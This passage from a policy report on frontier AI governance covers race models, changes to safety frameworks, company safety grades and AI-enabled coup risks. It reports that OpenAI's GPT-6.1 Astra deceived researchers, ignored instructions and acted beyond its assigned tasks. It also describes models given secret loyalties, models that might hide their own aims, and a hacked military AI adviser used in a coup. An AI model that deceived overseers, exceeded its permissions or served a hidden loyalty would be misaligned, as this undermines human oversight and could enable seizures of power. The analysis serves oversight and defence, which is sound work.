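| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

Safety never goes above 1, whatever the formula gives.

If two teams have e = 1, µ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each chooses s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, and half of its wins avoid disaster, so its average payoff is 0.25. If both took every precaution, they would win just as often and each would average 0.5. But if only one did so and the other stayed at 0.5, the cautious team would win one time in eight and average 0.125.

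Changing the inputs shows what drives the risk:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity (e) between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a larger µ, which means that skill matters more. More teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

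Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the model's creators. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of full precautions, which means an 80% chance of disaster. This result is an argument against asking developers to publish more, but *Racing to the Precipice* also warns that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. In a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared danger of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. An overseer can avoid some of the conflict between openness and secrecy by collecting capability results in confidence and publishing the safety findings.

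### What the race model leaves out

The model is a single contest with one winner. Real companies release many products, watch each other, and can change course between releases. They can also misjudge their own safety level, whereas teams in the model know theirs exactly. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, and no regulator or customer punishes recklessness.

Later models fill some of these gaps. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as repeated rounds in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. But it assumes that a risk endangers only the developer that takes it, which leaves out the harm to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Making developers pay for harm to others would therefore leave some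 of the pressure.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people playing such a game. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but it built up a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind drove unsafe play, and appetite for risk alone did not explain it. The participants were not AI executives, and again the risk was their own. Still, the result suggests that replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one may do less for safety than reducing the competitive pressure on whoever holds the job.

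The number of competitors is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could now afford to compete at the frontier.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning teams can take too many risks even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want only the common good, and who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic member decides for all of them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid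 too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose ten teams are each considering a dangerous training method, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With twenty teams, that chance rises to about 64%, even though each team could truthfully tell its overseer that it gets such decisions right 95% of the time.

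Bostrom and colleagues recommended a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to one another's judgement. If a team could go ahead only when at least one other team had independently reached the same conclusion, the 40% risk would fall to about 9%. Requiring all ten teams to agree would almost eliminate the risk, but it would also block some safe steps, as would Yudkowsky's rule of two consents. If each team wrongly rejected 5% of safe steps, requiring all ten to agree would block about 40% of them.

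The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and observes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. That warning is fair, and requiring consent would be a poor way to run ordinary research, but it makes more sense for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a model's weights. Real teams read the same papers and use similar tests, so their mistakes overlap. This brings the chance that somebody errs below 40%, but it also makes a second opinion less useful.

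### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. It lets a company set its rules before it has a finished model and a launch date. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and based it on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Each set of protections had a numbered "AI Safety Level", such as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

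Some of this worked. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to build classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

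Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It said that capability thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that federal politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

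The first reason is a real difficulty, and any future regulator will face it too. But it is a reason to write better thresholds, and it doesn't explain why the promise to stop had to go. The argument about competitors does explain this, but the promise was supposed to resist pressure from competitors. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, so it gave up a commitment about future models.

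Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its most demanding threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the usual pace is a ninefold improvement a year, the doubled pace would be 81-fold, because the second year's gain multiplies the first.

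Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger its models pose and the safeguards in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what happens next, then inform the board. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

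Anthropic has kept part of the old promise, but with conditions. If it has a model past that threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This is very close to the race model, in which the leader slows down for safety only as much as its lead allows.

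### The record across companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found the same retreat at other companies. According to the July edition, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backed away from its own. These three companies and Anthropic have also reversed earlier bans on military use. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no safety framework.

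Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the index's six categories, existential safety, covers a company's plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
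| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades depend on judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, and it could not check what the others reported. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their weights, since their customers add their own safeguards. The ranking is therefore less useful to an overseer than the specific findings, such as the reviewers' report that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. That may change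 soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of an internal check that worked is OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

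Earlier that year, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten security and monitoring, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. In July, Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's decisions count against that comment, because it had such a system and held it back.

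The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI will handle its next model. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, so it had new products to sell while it held this one back. It also set the release standard and ran the tests, and could have changed either. The tests caught a model that deceived people clumsily enough for them to notice, and a more skilled deceiver might have passed. Deciding not to release a model doesn't settle whether staff can use it internally. Outsiders are also far more likely to hear about a check that a company enforced than one it quietly waived.

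### Whether competition can help, and whether one company should slow down

Competition can also reward safety. Few businesses want an agent that lies to them or opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and other companies did copy it. But customers reward only the safety they can see. A hospital can tell whether a model ignores instructions, but it cannot easily tell whether the model would help someone else make a weapon. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues thought that developers and governments were most responsible for AI risks, while users and the public were most vulnerable to them. An overseer should therefore spend most of its effort on harms that customers would not notice or would not suffer themselves.

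A more difficult objection is that slowing one developer may help a worse one. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful company paused alone, the companies "with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this has not happened yet. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through this case, but their assumptions imply an answer. The two evenly matched teams from before faced a 50% chance of disaster. If one publicly commits to full safety and the other believes it, the second team's best choice of safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. The committed team also does better than before, getting 0.33 on average instead of 0.25.

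The result reverses if the rival takes no precautions regardless of what anyone else does. A team that insists on full safety then always loses, and disaster is certain. But cutting precautions to compete hardly helps, because even the careful team's best choice, a third of full safety, leaves a 93% chance of disaster. The careful team can do much more good if it has a large lead. If it knows it is 0.5 ahead of a reckless rival, it can keep almost half its precautions and still win.

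So a company that uses this argument should have to show that its nearest rival is reckless and that its own lead is large enough to matter. The top three companies have fairly similar scores in the index, so the first claim is hard to defend among them, though it is easier to make about some of the others. The argument also supports slowing everyone together. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted rivals in several countries to stop at the same time. No company offered to go first. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models.

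### Signs of haste

An overseer can look for haste in a company's records without judging anyone's motives. The most direct sign is a shortened test. The overseer should ask for the test plan the company wrote before it chose a launch date, and compare it with the tests that staff ran. Cuts matter most for rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and a team plans 3,500 trials over six weeks. If the team runs them all, it has a 97% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If managers cut the time to six days and the team runs only 500 trials, the chance falls to 39%.

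Tests can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after staff had used it widely inside the company. OpenAI introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use. The date staff first used a model therefore matters as much as its release date.

Rules rewritten near a release deserve the same attention. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One version came out in the month the company first switched on ASL-3 protections. Frequent revision may just mean that a company is learning, and Anthropic publishes a list of its changes. Reviewers can check whether the model about to launch would have passed under the previous version.

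The overseer should also find out whether anyone responsible for safety can block a deployment. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Asking when safety staff last objected to a launch, and what happened next, is more informative than checking job titles. If nobody can name an occasion, the overseer should speak to the safety staff without their managers present, and to any who have resigned.

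## Guarding against a deliberate seizure of power

A company can finish every safety test and still be dangerous if its leaders want power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It argues that the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

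The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy, and can run robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such system existed when the argument was written in April 2025, but its proponents thought one might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why coups have needed people

In a military coup, part of the armed forces abruptly takes over the government, while in an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one by one. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gave Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies.

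Both kinds depend on many people cooperating. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and the economy has to keep running. Davidson said that officers who had seized power in Ghana eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with their rule. Individuals can also refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, two senior American officials left their jobs rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him.

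But plotters do not need most of the army. Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that a military coup succeeds by persuading soldiers that it has already succeeded. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, and nobody wants to be on the losing side. A small force can therefore capture the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support it, and win if nobody contradicts the announcement. The same logic applies to military AI. Davidson thought that if 10% of the systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. Designing military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear would not stop a coup.

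Forethought's central claim is that AI workers could remove the need for human cooperation. A ruler who can replace soldiers, officials and engineers with obedient AI systems has much less to fear from refusals, strikes or resignations, and could even replace the people who helped with the coup.

### Three risk factors

A leader might openly make an institution's AI workers personally loyal to that leader. Forethought expects public pressure for AI that follows the law, especially in armies and governments, but leaders have ordinary reasons to prefer obedient systems long before they think of a coup. In one of its scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace senior engineers. Some staff want the system to refuse unethical requests, but managers argue that this would slow the work, so it follows any legal instruction. Putting a hidden loyalty into the next model might not break any law, so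 the system would help do it.

In the military version, a government in a hurry buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that the design of the US Constitution clearly points against a robot army that simply obeys the president, but he was not confident that its text forbids one. A better rule is also hard to write, because courts and officials may disagree about what the law requires during a constitutional crisis, and people can feed an AI false information about events.

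A secret loyalty could produce the same result without any public argument. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work was laborious and the resulting deception was crude. It would become easier if more capable models could hide their aims better and an executive could have AI systems do the work without any engineer knowing. Models with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to models they helped build, some of which might end up working in the government or the army.

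The last factor is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Every developer has exclusive access to each new model for a while. Executives could extend that period by citing security, or by keeping the best models to speed up their own research. A head of state would usually have to intervene in a company's work to get the same access.

Each factor makes the others more dangerous. A head of state with exclusive access to good political advice could plan how to get obedient systems into the army. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could give a model a secret loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss. Once obedient AI workers have replaced a company's engineers, fewer people can notice what the next model learns. Davidson was least sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thought its most obvious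 use would be to get loyal systems into important institutions.

### How many AI workers one company could have

Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. It assumed that AI would by then need no more computation than the human brain for the same work. The estimate is wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, and Forethought used a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Both ends imply that the company would have about 10^23 operations per second of computing power.

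An AI system can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, whereas the average American worker works about 1,800. Each copy can therefore do the work of nearly five people.

| Operations per second to match one brain | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion |

The copies could also think faster than people. A copy running at 10 times human speed for 24 hours would do as much thinking as a person does in 30 eight-hour days. But the computing power is fixed, so running each copy 10 times faster allows only a tenth as many copies.

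The range is too wide to support every conclusion Forethought draws from it. Forethought says one company could direct more labour towards military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today, "by orders of magnitude". About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. A company would have 2,500 times as many AI workers at the high end of the range, but only a quarter as many at the low end. Even that smaller number could exceed the number of people in a single field such as hacking, and Forethought expects AI workers to be more skilled than the average person. Many projects also have to wait for experiments, materials or factories, and extra thinking shortens those waits only up to a point.

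### From a company to a state

Forethought describes several ways that someone who controls an AI company could take control of a country. Models secretly loyal to the company's chief executive might help design the army's weapons and leave them under the executive's control. The company could also break into systems that it did not secretly control. If one developer's AI had designed most military systems in a hurry and reused the same software, a few flaws might be enough to take over most of them.

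A third way uses a company's robots instead of the army's own machines. In this scenario, a company automates its entire staff, attracts trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture small armed drones.

AI could also help conventional coup plotters. In another scenario, most military officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers hack it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. This serves the same purpose as the captured radio station Singh describes, but each officer gets the message privately from a source they trust.

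A head of state could also use their political power to take over AI development. For example, a government might merge the leading AI companies into one national project for security reasons and let only the president and a few officials use the project's best hacking tools.

The least speculative route is through openly loyal military AI, because a head of state can argue for it in public and the law may permit it. A company that builds hidden loyalties into its models has to keep its plan secret for years. Davidson pointed out that someone might invent a better test five years after a model's release, run it on a stored copy and find the hidden loyalty. He also admitted that an army would use hundreds of specialised systems, which contractors and military security staff would check, and that secretly controlling all of them might be impossible.

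### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI's founders were already divided in 2017 over the fear that one person might control AGI. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails during a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of the founders. OpenAI selected the emails, so they are not a neutral record, but they show what the founders said to each other at the time.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and its founders discussed setting up a company because they thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In an email that September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of perhaps 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. If everyone else on the board opposed the founders,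 he wrote, "we should probably lose".

On 20 September, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They said that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival company DeepMind, might create one. Yet the proposed structure gave Musk a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. They expected him to keep control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

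They also questioned Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. They did not understand why he wanted that title so much, and they asked how AGI connected to his political goals. They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money distract them from the question of control.

One passage anticipates Forethought's argument. Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual in it. Threatening to resign gives people leverage only while their leader still needs them.

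Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had not wanted AGI under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk gave a "hair-raising" answer, suggesting that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman added that Musk had called his control temporary but would not sign a contract that said so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Altman had an obvious interest in this account, since Musk was trying to have him removed. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

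In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. This would help prevent a reckless release, but it would not constrain a leader who used an AI privately without releasing it.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently had a capability that hardly anyone else had. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" encryption standards were unaffected. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

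They told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

This is a real case of exclusive access, although nothing suggests that either company misused it. Someone who could break widely used encryption might read messages between officials, steal money or forge instructions. It is reassuring, though, that two competing companies made the discoveries, so neither could count on being the only one to know, and that both reported them. Forethought recommends a similar order for hacking capabilities, in which the people who protect critical systems get access before others do.

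Withholding the details is also easy to defend, because publishing a method that worked against real systems would help criminals and hostile states as well as defenders. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, but neither affected any system in use.

But secrecy makes outsiders rely on the people who hold the secret. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly. Without the dates, nobody outside the companies and the government can check how long the companies knew before they told anyone, or what their staff did in the meantime. Official announcements did little to clear this up. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), from the news site The Rupture Brief, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December of "a significant threat" to systems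 protecting sensitive information. On the same day, three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

Telling the government reduces the danger from a rogue company more than the danger from a rogue government, because the few officials who share the secret could be the ones seizing power. An overseer would therefore want a court or a multiparty legislative committee to receive the dates and access records in confidence.

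Restricted access is also becoming a normal part of releasing a model. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This is a sensible way to keep such tools from criminals, but it also means that somebody has to decide who counts as trusted.

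### Would rivals or foreign states prevent it?

A plotter would have a much harder time if other companies had equally good AI. Those companies could look for hidden loyalties in each other's models, warn the government and supply the army with systems that the plotter did not control. Forethought accepts that the risk is far higher with a single leading project. If breakthroughs spread quickly, as LeCun argues, a company trying to take over alone is therefore less likely to succeed.

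Competition between AI companies is less reassuring as a safeguard against a head of state. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that rival companies could not install their own software on government-owned robots, however good it was. The president would rely on legal authority and possession of the robots, and so would not need better AI than everyone else.

Foreign states might resist a takeover that threatened them, but they have often tolerated coups that posed no threat to them. They also face the same danger at home. Davidson thought China and Russia were at very high risk of an executive coup because their leaders already had most of the power they would need.

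Adding more rivals could make developers less cautious, as usually happens in the race model. A single national project might ease the race and better protect its models from theft, but a plotter would then need to capture only one organisation. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary. If a government creates one, Forethought recommends letting several companies sell access to the project's models and having legislators, courts and preferably allied countries oversee the project.

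### The need for physical force

Weapons manufacturers have long had the means to arm a coup, yet Davidson knew of none that had used its own products to stage one. He explained that the weapons need soldiers, whom the army trains and who are loyal to the law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove an AI company chief executive's need for soldiers, and dependence on one developer's AI would remove the need to conspire with other companies.

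This makes the physical objection strong for now. It would weaken as armies bought crewless weapons, but an overseer can monitor those purchases. A secret robot army is harder to believe, because factories need land, electricity, machine tools and raw materials, and people notice deliveries. Forethought replies that general-purpose factories might look innocent until somebody converted them, which is a reason to inspect what a factory could make as well as what it makes today.

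The objection is weakest for coups that rely on persuasion and law, because a president who used AI to win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and find legal loopholes might never need armed force.

### Leaders who drift towards a coup

Very few people found an AI company to overthrow a government, but a company's leaders can still gain control of one through steps that each have a respectable reason. In a hypothetical case, a company limits its best model to ten people after an attempted theft. The chief executive, one of the ten, starts using it to prepare for meetings with ministers, then to plan a campaign against a bill that would split up the company. A year later, the company has so much influence over the legislature that no bill can pass without the chief executive's approval, even though the chief executive never decided to take power.

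Sutskever and Brockman feared this kind of change when they wrote that Musk might keep control despite his present intentions. Background checks and interviews would miss it, because the person has nothing to hide when they take the job.

The possibility of drift is one of the better reasons to think that safeguards could work. Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. A determined leader might remove a rule requiring two people to approve each use of an unrestricted model, but a leader who has never thought about seizing power has no reason to remove it, and so may never get the chance.

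### The danger from the AI itself

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised a modern version of Yudkowsky's 2003 argument that selfish builders would lose control of their AI. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the model might also be hiding aims of its own. An executive who used it to seize power could then be handing the country to the AI. Filan suggested that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and should not accept even a one-in-20 chance of that outcome.

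Davidson was not persuaded. The company could teach a model to pass outsiders' tests while secretly keeping better tests of its own, which might give it good reason to trust the model. He also expected people to be able to build secret loyalties before models could form and hide their own aims, because a large research effort can achieve more than a model working out its situation alone. And if the company had already decided that the model was safe enough to sell, making it loyal to the executive might not add much risk.

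He conceded that a plotter would have to get the AI into the army faster than competitors did, and that fear of misalignment would be a reason to hold back. That fear offers some protection, but a leader who trusts the company's tests too much would go ahead. The coup might then succeed until the AI displaced the person who had launched it. Forethought therefore treats coups as a danger whether or not anyone solves alignment.

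Davidson was defending his own argument in that conversation, and his estimates of what future models will be able to do are guesses. The case for precautions does not depend on all of them, because a person with openly obedient machines and enough legal authority would not need a secret loyalty or a superhuman strategist to seize power.

### How experts rate the risk

The survey by Saeri and colleagues included a category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". On average, experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, or 11% with practical countermeasures. The 95% confidence interval for the 18.0% estimate ran from 12.1% to 24.8%.

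The researchers ran the three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about, and divided 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. The average severity for power centralisation was 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 shared by the three highest risks. When every expert could name three top concerns from the full list of 24, 23.5% chose power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

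These figures are not estimates of the chance of a coup. The category also covers inequality and unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and an expert could count losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. According to the study, specialists in a risk also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys. The confidence interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, and does not correct for any of these problems.

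The effect of countermeasures may be more informative than the headline number. Experts thought practical measures would cut the danger from competition between developers by more than half, to 7%, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One participant explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes alone cannot easily change.

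Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI itself. He thought extra work on coups would do more good because fewer people were working on them, but he said he had not compared the risks in depth.

### What an overseer can look for

Forethought proposed most of the safeguards in the table below. The early signs mostly follow from its scenarios, and nobody has tested how well they predict a seizure of power.

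| Risk factor | Early signs | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Managers remove legal or ethical limits from internal agents to save time. A government orders systems that put one official's commands above the law. AI replaces staff in bodies that check the leader, such as electoral commissions. | Train all models, including internal ones, to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Require several officials to approve large military operations. Buy military AI from several independent developers. Give weapons an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI. |
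| Secret loyalty | A few people add a stage of training that they do not record. Executives delete training records or old weights. The team that trains a model can read the tests meant to catch it. | Give independent auditors the model, its training data and the code. Have different people train and test it. Store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places, so that later changes show up. |
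| Exclusive access | The gap between internal and public models widens. The list of people who can use the best model shrinks to a few executives or officials. Someone can use a version without refusals or logs. | Share capabilities with staff, auditors and several branches of government. Log all use and have more than one group review it. Put safeguards into any plan for a single national project before it starts. |

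How widely to share access to an AI capability depends on the capability, but giving one person sole access is always the worst arrangement. Forethought would make general strategic advice from AI widely available, because it is useful to most people and dangerous mainly when only one side has it. Staff and auditors should both have access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody can use it to give a model a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find. AI that can design weapons should stay restricted, with several public bodies overseeing its use.

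Most early signs of a power grab have innocent explanations. A company may limit who can use its system because it has caught a thief, and a general may want a simple chain of command because complicated ones fail in battle. An overseer can act on a sign without proving bad intentions, by asking for a second person who can see and stop what the leader does and for an end date for the special arrangement. Honest leaders lose little by agreeing to both in writing, and they have the most reason to agree early, while nobody knows who will be in charge when the technology becomes powerful enough to misuse.

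## Settling who commands the project and who can remove them

A chief executive who agrees to let a colleague stop certain actions gives up very little if the chief executive can dismiss that colleague the next morning. Every safeguard inside a developer depends on who sits above it, which may be a board of directors, a trust, a parent company or a government. These bodies often look stronger in a company's charter than they turn out to be. An overseer can get a fair idea of a body's real power by asking five questions:

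- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? People who owe their seats to the chief executive will find it hard to vote against the chief executive.
- What can it veto? A board that can only replace the chief executive has to start a crisis to stop one doubtful launch, so it will usually let the launch go ahead.
- What does it learn without asking? Directors cannot ask about a model they have never heard of.
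- Who pays? This covers the members' own fees and shares as well as the project's bills.
- What happens if staff or investors refuse to follow it? A board cannot train, guard or switch off a model by itself.

Charters and contracts usually answer the first two questions. The last one may get no answer until there is a crisis.

### Yudkowsky's test of command

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, proposed a different test. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need, and his colleagues at MIRI published it in 2022 after several failed attempts at a revision they liked. One of the six dimensions is "trustworthy command", which concerns the people who have legal and practical control of the project's intellectual property, including any AGI it is running. The other five are secrecy about research,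 security against spies, commitment to the common good, a deep grasp of the alignment problem, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful projects.

| Grade | What trustworthy command requires |
|---|---|
| Token | Power is not in the hands of people who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI or who want an AGI in every household. |
| Improving | A contract gives control of the intellectual property to a research group that understands alignment, and not to the board. |
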